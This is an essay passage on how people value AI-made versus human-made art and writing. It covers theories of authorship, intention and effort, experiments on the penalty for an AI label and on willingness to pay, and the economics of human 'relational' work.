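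Newer evidence weakens part of this argument. Chiang called AI fiction "terrible" in 2024, but judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment have since preferred passages by specially trained models to passages by human writers. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang still told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities that he found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work. But his argument about credit doesn't depend on the prose being bad. If a story is superb and the person who prompted it chose 1% of it, a reader who admires the other 99% isn't learning much about that person.

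Photography tests the argument, since a camera records thousands of leaves that nobody chose. Chiang answers that photographers turned out to have a vast number of choices, though people took a while to notice, and that a text prompt leaves no comparable room for choice. He may be right about the prompts of 2024. But if photographs can be art, the proportion of the detail that a person chose can't be what matters. It seems more important that the person's choices control whatever makes the picture worth looking at, and how far they do so depends on the tool. Chiang partly accepts this. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to get 20 for an exhibition, and Chiang seems willing to call those art, though he suspects Miller was using the program for something it wasn't meant to do. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, goes further and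 says that AI art is real, though not revolutionary.

Found objects are harder to reconcile with Chiang's view that art requires many choices. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp took a factory-made urinal, signed it "R. Mutt", called it *Fountain* and submitted it to an exhibition. He made only a handful of choices. Anyone who accepts *Fountain* as art has to accept that a few interesting choices can be enough.

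A theory of authorship based on responsibility fits such cases better. In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Irvin (2005) argues that artists who take over other people's images are authors because they bear ultimate responsibility for the objectives they pursue. A forger doesn't, because forgery fixes the main objectives. By this standard, someone who uses AI to make a picture for their own purposes could well be its author. But an author doesn't deserve credit for every part of a work. People don't praise Duchamp for the porcelain of *Fountain*, but they often praise an AI image for lighting or brushwork that the person using the AI may not have chosen.

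The best-known test case is a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney. It won a prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and people online were outraged when they learned how he had made it. Allen reported trying 624 prompts, according to Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* (2023). At 16 words each, they would come to about 10,000 words, the length of Chiang's imaginary short story. But each word of a story adds to the ones before it, while many of Allen's prompts presumably produced pictures that he threw away. He seems more like a photographer who takes 624 frames and keeps one. On Dutton's view, he deserves admiration for using an idea of what he wanted to guide his selection, but not for painting.

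### Poems and practical messages

Dutton and Chiang both assume that an audience should care how a work came about. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1954, first published in 1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that a critic shouldn't judge a poem by what its author intended. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, his intention can't rescue it. They compare judging a poem to judging a pudding, where all that matters is whether it works. They say a poem's meaning comes from grammar, dictionaries and the rest of a shared language, and that the poem "belongs to the public".

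Wimsatt and Beardsley's main example is a line by John Donne, "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in astronomy took this to be about the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley point out that this motion is smooth and regular, so it fits badly with the commotion Donne is describing. They think he means an earthquake, and they base this on the words of the poem rather than on the books he read.

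The best reason to think that an AI poem doesn't mean less than a human one is that two readers could have the same argument about a poem by Claude, and one of them could be right. This is compatible with much of what Dutton says, because readers who discover that a machine wrote a poem can still read its lines the same way but stop admiring the supposed poet. One reader quoted in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) still thought a text skilful after learning of the AI's part in it, but said it didn't "feel heartfelt".

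Wimsatt and Beardsley make an exception, though, for practical messages, which they say succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention behind them. Apologies and love letters are clearly practical messages, and a eulogy is partly one, since the mourners want to hear what this daughter thinks of her father. So someone who fully accepts *The Intentional Fallacy* can still care a great deal about who wrote an apology.

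### Effort as evidence of regard

People can't see into each other's minds, so they look for evidence. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies something about a person's mind. The paper describes two ways this can work, and a good apology uses both.

One explanation is costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology. Suppose that a man who values a friendship would spend up to three hours repairing it, and a man who doesn't would spend up to ten minutes. If a good apology takes an hour to write, only the man who cares will write one, so the friend who receives it can tell that he cares. This works as long as the apology takes between ten minutes and three hours, so it still works if AI cuts the hour to thirty minutes. If AI cuts it to one minute, both men will send a good apology and the friend can't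 tell them apart.

The other is proof of knowledge. A man normally can't say in detail what he did and why it hurt unless he has thought about it from his friend's side. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that an apology needs both kinds of proof. A heartfelt apology for the wrong offence fails, and so does an accurate one that seems to have taken no effort.

AI need not weaken a speech and an apology equally. If a daughter tells ChatGPT how her father once drove all night to bring her a forgotten passport, her speech about him still shows that she knew him, even if ChatGPT wrote the sentences. AI can weaken an apology more, because a system that has read the whole quarrel can work out for the sender what he did wrong.

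Experiments broadly support this account. In the Bar-Ilan study of apologies, readers penalised heavy use of AI but not help with spelling and grammar, which saves little thought. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* reports research in which about 40% of participants considered a supervisor sincere when AI had helped a lot with a workplace email, and over 80% when it had helped a little. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues with 3,935 British participants. People who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows seemed less caring and less trustworthy, even when they were honest about it and had good reasons. Using it for code or schedules drew much less criticism, as one would expect if effort matters as a sign of affection.

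*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) adds that readers think messages labelled as AI-assisted reveal less about the sender's moral character. They treat a kind message as weaker evidence of kindness, and presumably a nasty one as weaker evidence of nastiness, which is slightly different from thinking badly of the sender.

Chiang makes a stronger claim, that any writing worth a reader's attention results from effort by the person who wrote it. This can't be right as it stands, because a neighbour's hasty text saying that the house is on fire deserves attention. A better counterexample comes from Chiang's own essay, which says that a sincere "I'm sorry" is valuable even though countless people have said it before. Saying it takes about a second. If two effortless words can be valuable, effort must usually matter as evidence of something else.

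But the evidence theory doesn't explain everything either. It implies that words that took little effort should do little harm between people who already trust each other. Tori McCun's sisters presumably never doubted that she loved their father, but they were still uneasy about the eulogy she wrote with ChatGPT. Perhaps they felt she owed it to him to find the words herself.

### Borrowed words

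People have long borrowed words to express their feelings. In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) studied 131 public posts, videos and articles about using AI in romantic relationships. One commenter compared it to choosing a nice greeting card, where the thought is what counts. Chiang had already pointed out that everyone knows the sender didn't write the greeting card. Most people would feel dishonest copying a Hallmark verse by hand and presenting it as their own.

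Ghostwriters fit the same pattern. Peggy Noonan drafted Ronald Reagan's address after the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and it moved many people who knew that presidents have speechwriters. Reagan chose to say those words and was answerable for them, which is most of what the public expects from a president. A wife usually expects more than that from a love letter. Wang and Luppi describe a woman who found out that ChatGPT had written every card her husband had given her and several months of his apologies. The top commenter on her post objected mainly to the lying.

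The best defence of AI-written messages is that they help people who have the feeling but can't find the words. One anonymous poster knew they were sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. Wang and Luppi separate the work of having a feeling from the work of putting it into words, and only the second is easy to hand over. Judging affection by eloquence was never very fair to people like this. A fluent husband can write a lovely letter in ten minutes without meaning much by it, while a devoted one who finds writing difficult may struggle all evening and still sound cold. If AI helps the second husband, it may give his wife a truer idea of what he feels.

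However, a feeling can't always be separated from the words used to express it. Another user couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT asked them a question. ChatGPT may have helped them recognize what they already felt, or it may have suggested a feeling that they then adopted, and it would be hard to know which.

Some recipients react well. Most participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One, Kelly, almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI system how to talk to her. All the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, which probably made them more sympathetic. Wang and Luppi found far more bad reactions to disclosure than good ones, but they had searched for posts about difficulty and discovery. Neither source can show how common each reaction is.

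### Effort, authorship and sincerity

Effort, authorship and sincerity usually go together when a person writes without help, so it is hard to tell which an audience cares about. Experiments that vary effort and AI use separately make this easier to tell.

| | Much effort | Little effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | The daughter writes the eulogy over two evenings. Sincerity carries the meaning, and the effort is evidence of it. | A man says "I'm sorry" at once and means it. Sincerity carries the meaning without help from effort. |
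| **With AI** | Kelly's mother asks an AI system how to get closer to her. The effort carries the meaning, whoever suggested the words. | A husband copies ChatGPT's love note into a card. He may be sincere, but the note gives his wife almost no evidence of it. |

Kelly's mother and the husband both used AI, so AI alone can't explain why Kelly was moved and the husband's wife would probably be hurt. The mother's effort was also directed at Kelly. If she had spent the same hours on a prompt for a poem about motherhood in general, Kelly might have felt much less.

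Low effort isn't always a fault, either. The man who says "I'm sorry" and the husband with the card both made very little effort, but the apology is at least the man's own. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that people were more likely to think a writer should disclose AI use when the AI had done a large share of the work, but that the writer's low effort made no significant difference. So authorship seems to matter to people apart from effort, at least when they are deciding what they should be told.

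Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897) shows why a work might mean less when AI did most of the making. Christian loves Roxane but can't express himself, so Cyrano, who also loves her, writes his letters for him. Cyrano is sincere and takes enormous trouble over the letters, but they still mislead Roxane, who falls in love with the mind she finds in them and believes it is Christian's. A love letter written by AI could mislead its reader in the same way. Authorship probably matters less when a daughter gives a eulogy for her father, because the mourners have come to hear about him rather than to get to know her.

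## Do audiences value human effort, and will they pay for it?

Mourners at a funeral know the speaker, but strangers make most of what people read, hang on their walls or give as presents. A stranger's effort isn't evidence of affection for anyone in the audience, but people often seem to like a thing more when they think its maker worked hard on it.

In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues named the habit of judging quality by effort the "effort heuristic". In their first experiment, everyone read the same poem, but some people were told that the poet had spent four hours on it and others that he had spent 18. The second group thought the poem was better. In another experiment, people compared two abstract paintings by one artist. Half were told that the first had taken four hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. Both groups tended to prefer whichever painting had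 supposedly taken longer, and this was true of self-described experts as well as novices. A third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour, and the stated hours made more difference when the picture was blurred, as one would expect if people need the shortcut most when they can't judge quality directly.

Ignazio Ziano and colleagues later repeated the first two experiments and got mixed results. The makers in the 2004 experiments were also all human. Someone who hears that a machine painted a picture learns both that no person painted it and that it probably took seconds. So experiments with AI can show fairly well whether there is a human premium, but they are much worse at showing the reason for it.

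### The same picture with two labels

Most experiments on the human premium work like *Bot or not*, the study of short stories by people and AI. They randomly label the same work as human-made for some participants and AI-made for others, so any reliable difference in the ratings must come from the label, whoever made the work.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity*, ran six experiments at Columbia University on how people judge art labelled as AI-made or human-made, with 2,965 participants in total. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half with each label. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The drop was larger for how expensive a picture seemed (0.45 points) and how skilfully painted it seemed (0.30). More than 70% of participants in this experiment said they couldn't have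 told the two kinds apart without the labels.

Everyone in that experiment saw both labels, which encourages comparison. In the second experiment, 415 people saw only pictures with AI labels, only pictures without labels, or a mixture in which they didn't know which were which. People still judged the pictures with AI labels less expensive and less skilful than the unlabelled ones, but many of the other differences, such as those in complexity and colourfulness, were no longer reliable. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that such differences in design may explain why earlier studies contradicted one another.

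In Columbia's sixth experiment, researchers told 527 people they were looking at paintings for sale in a private gallery, where most cost $150. People who believed AI had made the first painting valued it 62% lower than people who believed an artist called Jamie Kendricks had made it. This is the most quoted number from the Columbia research. The people who believed AI had made the painting also guessed that it had taken 77% less time.

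In the sixth experiment, separate groups rated the first painting, so the 62% gap didn't depend on seeing the two labels side by side. Columbia Business School's summary therefore overstates the research when it says that people rated human-made art as more creative and valuable only when they saw it alongside AI art. Comparison did affect creativity ratings. In three of the experiments, people rated a painting with a human label as more creative if the one before it had an AI label than if both had human labels. Horton therefore advises artists at fairs to remind visitors how much of the art on Etsy comes from algorithms.

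A better reason to be careful with the 62% is that the AI label described a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord", which is not how artists use image generators. It certainly doesn't describe how Jason Allen worked, since he used 624 prompts. The figure is also a difference between prices people wrote down for an imaginary sale.

Labels affect opinions of writing too, though apparently less. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found that disclosing AI use made no meaningful difference. But *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, readers consistently thought less of a piece when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's business school.

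The researchers also tried to remove the penalty for stories that readers believed AI had written. They gave the AI a name and a gender, showed readers an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, and replaced the human characters in the stories with animals, aliens and robots. None of this worked reliably. In the last experiment, they switched to prize-winning stories by human writers, in case the AI stories had been poor. Readers who thought AI had written these stories still liked them less.

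Audiences seem to care what the AI did. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that ratings of essays and stories fell especially when AI had helped generate new content. Ratings often also varied more, so a lower average can hide readers who don't mind at all.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combines many experiments in a meta-analysis. Labelling a work as AI-made had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning and knowledge, such as how profound the work is or how much skill went into it. It had a small negative effect on feelings such as liking and awe. It also had a small effect on how people saw basic features like colour, though only six studies measured that.

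The results varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias against AI art is a fixed feature of how people respond to art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the bias was stronger among older people, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that it may be temporary, like the early hostility to photography. That could be right, but comparing people of different ages can't show whether today's twenty-year-olds will feel the same way at sixty.

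### When people have to pay

People can rate a picture lower on a questionnaire, or promise to pay more for a human-made one, without spending any money. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people, most of them students, whether they would be willing to pay more for human-made creative work, and 72.9% said yes. The question didn't specify a work or a price, and the researchers had first shown participants examples with visible signs of effort to get them thinking about it.

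East Carolina University reported a similar preference in *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026). It illustrated the article with an AI-generated cartoon of two of the researchers, made from a simple prompt in a minute or two. This was presumably a joke, but many people who say they prefer human art would probably also use AI for an illustration like this.

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) recruited 654 Americans, told them about an acclaimed short-story writer named Jason Brown, and had them all read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it. The other half were told nothing more, so they had every reason to think it was Brown's. In the story, a professor who is struggling to finish a novel gets an email from a student who has used AI for an assignment. The researchers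 stopped the story just as the professor begins to reply and asked people what they would actually give up to read the rest.

People could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of dull work copying out text. If asked only for a number, they might have bid low to save money or high to seem generous, so the researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. Each person states the most they would pay, and then a price is drawn at random. Anyone whose maximum is at least as high as the price gets the ending and pays the price drawn, not their maximum. Everyone else keeps the money and doesn't find out what the professor did.

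Under these rules, a reader does best to say what the ending is really worth to her. If it is worth 20 cents but she says 10, and the price turns out to be 15, she misses something she would have been glad to buy. If she says 40 and the price turns out to be 30, she has to pay 30 cents for something worth 20. Lying can't get her a better price, because her number doesn't affect the price.

The AI label lowered people's ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and less worthy of publication in a top literary journal. But they offered almost as much money and work to finish reading it. The average bid was about 18 cents, and it differed by 0.2 cents between people who saw the AI label and those who didn't. The work they offered differed by about 2.4 seconds, and their reading time by around 2%. None of these three differences was statistically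 significant.

The researchers also asked people who thought the story was by AI whether they would have paid a different amount if a human had written it, and asked the reverse of those who thought they were reading Brown. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing. In that group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation and slightly reduced reading time, but it didn't significantly reduce the money or work people offered for the story.

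This is the best evidence that people mostly don't pay the premium they say they would for human work. It is stronger because the comparison was between ChatGPT and an acclaimed author rather than an anonymous human, which should have widened any gap in bids. However, people were bidding for the end of a story they had already half read. Someone who wants to know what the professor writes back may pay to find out regardless of who wrote the story. The result doesn't show whether the same people would have started a story by ChatGPT or bought a book of them. The stakes were also tiny, although Abel and Johnson's sample was large enough to make it unlikely that the label lowered bids by more than 0.18 standard deviations.

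One of the 16 experiments on the disclosure penalty had a similar outcome. Readers could give up ten cents to read another piece, and the label made no detectable difference to whether they did.

An auction of pictures is closer to an ordinary purchase, because the buyer takes something home. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned laboratory auctions for 240 people, using pictures that people in an online survey couldn't reliably identify as made by humans or AI. The follow-up paper, *No silver lining* (2025), reported that consumers were indifferent between human and AI production.

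The team then designed larger auctions for the general public, which led to *A Silver Lining?* (2026). Under their plan, also called *Valuing AI Art* (2026), each person gets £12 and ten chances to bid in a group of four, either for small art prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A person who values a mug at £5 should therefore bid £5. Bidding £4 wouldn't make the mug cheaper if she won, but it could lose her the mug to someone who bid £4.50. The researchers predicted that people would bid less for AI prints and AI haiku, so they evidently didn't think their laboratory result had settled the question.

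Buyers also care about what a picture looks like. In *The Creativity of AI*, researchers commissioned watercolour landscapes from artists and had an image generator produce its own versions. The AI landscapes drew higher bids. Even if buyers pay a premium for human work, it could be too small to help an artist whose customers prefer the look of the AI picture.

These experiments suggest that people's ratings and promises exaggerate what they will pay, at least for small things they buy in private, such as the last 400 words of a short story. This may not hold for a wedding present or a painting for the living room, since a buyer may look at a painting for decades and tell visitors who made it.

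### Favourites without labels

Most pictures online have no trustworthy label, so people have to guess whether AI made them. In the autumn of 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran an "AI Art Turing Test", in which readers judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. AI had made 26 of them, and the organiser had left out any with obvious defects such as mangled hands. Half of the 11,123 participants got 60% or less right, compared with the 50% expected from pure guessing.

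Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, used the responses to ask whether people think a human made the pictures they love. Among the 9,152 who had judged their own favourite, 76.6% called it human. Only 54.6% of everyone else said the same about those pictures. Some people call nearly everything human, though, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues allowed for both with the model

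Judged human = β × favourite + person + picture + error

where "person" stands for how readily someone says "human" in general, and "picture" for how human a picture looks to people in general. What remains, β, is the extra chance that someone calls a picture human when it is their favourite. It came to 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures, and it was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4). So it can't be explained by people recognising a famous painting that they already loved.

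People who dislike AI art were not much protected by their dislike:

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | AI-made favourites they believed were human | Had an AI-made favourite and believed it was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

The people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI pictures less often. But when they chose one, four out of five thought a human had made it, partly because they chose pictures that looked human-made to everyone. So more than a third of this group loved an AI picture that they believed was made by a human.

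The link has three possible explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person painted it, which would be the human premium appearing even without a label. They may enjoy the picture first and then infer that a person made it, assuming that anything so moving must have come from a human mind. Or something in the picture, such as an air of intention, may make people both like it and think it human. Chen and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations. The link was stronger among the people most hostile to AI art (24.8 points) than among its keenest admirers (16.6), as one would expect if belief affects enjoyment. But the admirers have little reason to enjoy a picture less because AI made it, so some of them probably inferred from their enjoyment that a person had made it.

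In the art test, people named a favourite only after making all their guesses, so they might have chosen it to match those guesses. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before judging who had written it. With each extra point for quality on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written the poem. These readers rated the AI poems higher overall, so this tendency led them to misjudge who had written the poems.

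People can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In 2026 somebody presented a real Monet as AI-made. Stunts like this are a fair reply to anyone who claims they can always see that AI art lacks a soul, but they are weaker evidence than the Columbia experiments. The people who comment on a picture online are not a random sample. Measuring the label's effect would also require a second group that saw the same painting under Monet's name.

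### Effort, a mind, ethics or status

If people value a human maker, they might value the effort, the presence of a mind, how their money helps artists, or how owning the work makes them look to others.

There is some evidence that audiences rate AI-labelled work lower because they think less effort went into it. At Columbia, the AI label lowered people's estimates of painting time by 77%, which shows that they connect the label with less work. In several of the writing experiments, the penalty disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much effort readers thought had gone into a piece. But adjusting for how authentic the piece seemed also removed the penalty, and did so in every experiment that measured authenticity. Neither result proves much about causes, because readers who dislike a story may give it low ratings for everything.

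Work that a person makes with AI is a better test of whether audiences reward effort. If they do, they should value it less than human work but more than AI work, since a person has done some of it. Audiences did this at Columbia, but in the writing experiments, readers who were told that a person had written the prize-winning stories using AI penalised them just as much as stories they thought AI had written alone. Perhaps readers don't picture much effort when they hear that a writer used AI. Or perhaps, for writing, they care about whether the words are the writer's own, which would fit the last section's finding that low effort alone didn't make people want disclosure.

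People's estimates of how much the human did are also easy to change. In Columbia's sixth experiment, everyone saw a painting by an artist, Avery Taylor, working with AI. They credited Taylor with 54% of the work if they had just seen an AI painting, and 37% if they had just seen a human one. An effort heuristic can't be very precise if estimates of effort depend on what people have just seen.

There is also evidence that people value the human mind behind a work. According to VU Amsterdam, Kobe Millet and colleagues found that people who consider creativity exclusively human were especially likely to be unimpressed by art with an AI label. That belief probably wouldn't matter so much if audiences cared only about how long a work took. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest this, since people who are moved by a picture seem to infer that a person made it, rather than that it took a long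 time to make.

In Zhang and Gosline's study of persuasive writing and advertising, which MIT Sloan summarises, people thought more of a piece when they knew a human had made it, but no less of one when they knew AI had. Whether the premium for human work appears as a bonus for humans or a penalty for AI depends on what people assume about unlabelled work. In the Columbia study, most people assumed that humans had made the unlabelled pictures, so an AI label could only lower their opinion of them. As more of what people see comes from AI, they may start to assume that unlabelled work does too, and a human label would then add more.

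Ethical motives are harder to test. Of the people in Abel and Johnson's experiment who said they would pay more for human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful, 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods, and 33% said they had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. But participants paid for the story's ending out of a bonus from the researchers and had no reason to think Jason Brown would get any of the money, so someone who buys novels to support novelists had no reason to bid more. The experiment may therefore have missed some willingness to pay more for ethical reasons, although ethics wouldn't explain why people found the same story less atmospheric.

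Private bidding also leaves out status, because a person bidding alone at a computer has nobody to show off to. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* cites an example from 1899, when the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy. He thought that even if nobody could tell them apart, people would value the handmade one more once they knew which it was, partly because owning it displays wealth. Status is also hard to separate from exclusivity, the appeal of having something few others can.

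The weight of each motive probably depends on the purchase. Someone who buys a mug from a potter at a market may want to support her, whether or not anyone else sees the mug, while someone who buys a signed print may want guests to notice it. No experiment so far has separately varied effort, the kind of maker, where the money goes and who is watching, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that audiences pay for effort.

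### A mistake or a preference?

Researchers often call the effect of the AI label a bias, which suggests that people are making a mistake, and sometimes they are. A picture is equally colourful whoever made it, so a person who sees duller colours after reading "AI-made" is mistaken. So is a reader who finds a story more predictable because of its label.

But if someone asks how skilful a painter was, it is highly relevant that there was no painter. Dutton makes this point about the speeded-up piano recording, and it explains why it would be strange to expect ratings of skill to stay the same. People may also say a gallery should charge less simply because they expect other buyers to pay less, and they could be right.

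It's also reasonable to like a thing for how it was made. Many people pay more for eggs from hens that live outdoors, without claiming to taste the difference. Similarly, most people in Columbia's first experiment knew they couldn't have told the pictures apart and still preferred the ones labelled as human-made, so their preference didn't rest on a false belief about what they were looking at. It would be unreasonable if it rested on some other false belief, for example that human writers never use formulas or that nobody spends long on a picture made with AI.

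Even so, people seem unwilling to pay for human effort. They may sincerely prefer it, but too weakly to change a small purchase, which unfortunately leaves artists little better off financially than if audiences had no preference. In the same way, people who sincerely object to battery farming also eat omelettes in cafés without asking about the eggs.

The picture most often chosen as a favourite in the AI Art Turing Test was an AI picture called *Riverside Cafe*, and 69% of the people who judged it thought a human had made it. Suppose one of its fans, who hates AI art, buys a print from a seller who says a person painted it. She enjoys it for years and never learns the truth. If her preference for human work is only a bias, the seller has done her no harm and perhaps a small favour, but if it is reasonable, he has cheated her, however much she likes the picture.

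## Could slow human work keep a place in the economy?

Even if people won't pay much extra for human work now, they might once most other things cost them very little. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that they will. He expects spending and jobs to move to what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. Nurses, therapists and bespoke tailors already work in it.

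His opening example is Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafés, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. The example is suggestive, but only the notes need a human, since an automated café could also offer ceramic cups and better seats.

### Where the savings go

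Imas's main precedent is farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Food became cheap, and people spent the savings on other things.

Income elasticity measures how much spending on a good changes with income when prices stay the same. If a household's income rises by 10% and its spending on restaurants rises by 15%, restaurants have an income elasticity of 1.5 and take up more of the budget. If its spending on groceries rises by only 3%, their elasticity is 0.3 and their share shrinks. Imas thinks relational goods, like restaurants in this example, take up more of the budget as income rises. In a 2022 American survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for things like eating out, entertainment and education.

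Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, raises the relative price of slow work when other work gets faster. Suppose a worker can make one chair or carve one spoon in an hour, so the two cost the same. If a machine then lets her make ten chairs an hour, the spoon will become a luxury that costs as much as ten chairs, even though it still takes an hour to carve. This happens because nobody will carve spoons for much less than they could earn making chairs.

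Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model that allows for both income and price effects and fitted it to postwar data from 39 countries and household data from the United States and India. According to Imas, they attribute over 75% of the movement between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to prices. But the sectors in the model are agriculture, manufacturing and services, not machine-made and human-made goods. People bought many services from humans because no machine could provide them. Many travellers, for example, stopped paying travel agents once they could book flights online.

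Suppose a household spends 90 a week on things machines could make, such as clothes and software, and 10 on human-made things. If the price of the first group falls by nine-tenths, the household can buy everything it bought before for 19. The effect on demand for human-made things depends on how it spends the remaining 81.

| Part of the 81 spent on human-made things | Total spent on human-made things | Total spent on machine-makeable things |
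|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 |
| A tenth | 18.1 | 81.9 |
| A fifth | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| Half | 50.5 | 49.5 |

If the household spends a fifth of the 81 it saves on human-made things, their share of its budget rises from 10% to about 26%. It gives up little by doing this, because it also gets about eight times as many machine-made things as before. Even without a special taste for human work, if it splits the 81 in the same proportions as its old budget, the human-made share rises to 18%. However, Baumol's effect means that some of the extra money may go on higher prices. If human-made things doubled in price, 26.2 would buy only 31% more of them than before.

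The table leaves out the possibility that the household spends less than 10 on human-made things because machines have started making something new that it wants more. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, considers this the likelier outcome. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagines a Mongolian of the distant past predicting the effects of automation. This person might have expected people to get all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they could want and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented a vast number of other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible.

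Imas replies that singers are the wrong test, because the relational sector also includes teaching, health care and hospitality. In his essay, he says such work already employs nearly 50 million Americans. This is a good reply about employment in general, but it is less helpful to anyone hoping to make a living from singing or another craft that a machine can imitate.

### Wanting what others can't have

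Imas also expects demand for human work to keep growing for a psychological reason. Drawing on the French philosopher René Girard, he argues that people want things partly because other people want them and can't have them. Unlike the appetite for food, the desire for an advantage over the neighbours has no obvious limit.

Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested how barring some people from buying a product affected what others would offer for it. In Imas's account of the experiments, offers roughly doubled when participants learned that a random group would be shut out. The product was identical and nobody knew who the buyers were, so participants weren't showing off. In auctions, randomly excluding potential bidders raised the seller's expected revenue more than letting in extra ones did.

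Imas and Graelin Mandel then ran an experiment on how exclusivity affects the value of human and AI art. People bid real money for physical art prints. The researchers told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and varied whether it was the only copy or one of many (500, in the version Imas described to Patel). Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI one. Imas thinks this is because people assume that anything made with AI could always be produced again.

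He told Patel that the number of copies made "no difference" to the AI print, which doesn't fit the 21% in his essay. Perhaps he was speaking loosely, or the 21% wasn't statistically reliable. In both versions, exclusivity adds more to human work than to AI work. The Financial Times article *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* describes what seems to be the same experiment and quotes its finding that even "trace amounts of AI involvement" substantially reduced a print's value.

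This helps painters more than novelists. A painting is a single object, but a publisher hopes to sell as many copies of a novel as possible, and the human-made print lost much of its appeal when there were 500 of them. Code is even easier to copy. Exclusivity is also an uncomfortable basis for defending craft, because a buyer who pays extra for it is paying for other people to go without, which has nothing to do with how carefully anyone worked.

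### Human company and human craft

In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, Imas calls artists and performers "kind of red herrings". He says baristas are a better example because customers like dealing with a person. He told Patel that a doctor's job would belong to the relational sector even if the doctor only delivered the diagnosis and comforted the patient while machines did the rest, provided patients would pay more for a human to do that part.

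That doctor would keep her job without practising diagnosis. Similarly, a family might pay a funeral celebrant to sit with them, listen to their stories and read the eulogy aloud, and not mind that an AI system had written it. The celebrant's work would be human and might well be slow, but she wouldn't need to be able to write. Demand for human company can grow a lot without creating much demand for prose or code written by people.

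Imas gives a partial answer in an earlier essay, *Someday we will all be artists*. He describes discovering the band Geese and immediately reading everything he could find about its members, which changed how he heard the songs. People do often care who is behind a song or a novel. But in his other example, fans pay thousands of dollars to be in the same stadium as Taylor Swift, when a recording costs very little. He also doesn't extend the argument to programming, which he groups with truck driving as work that AI will affect very differently from art.

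Many people also buy creative work for a practical use rather than out of interest in the artist. Samuel Goldberg, who studied an online marketplace with over 3.2 million images, told Stanford GSB that buyers there might be bloggers illustrating a post or businesses that need a picture for a pamphlet. Such buyers probably won't look into the photographer's background.

### Whether the money reaches ordinary makers

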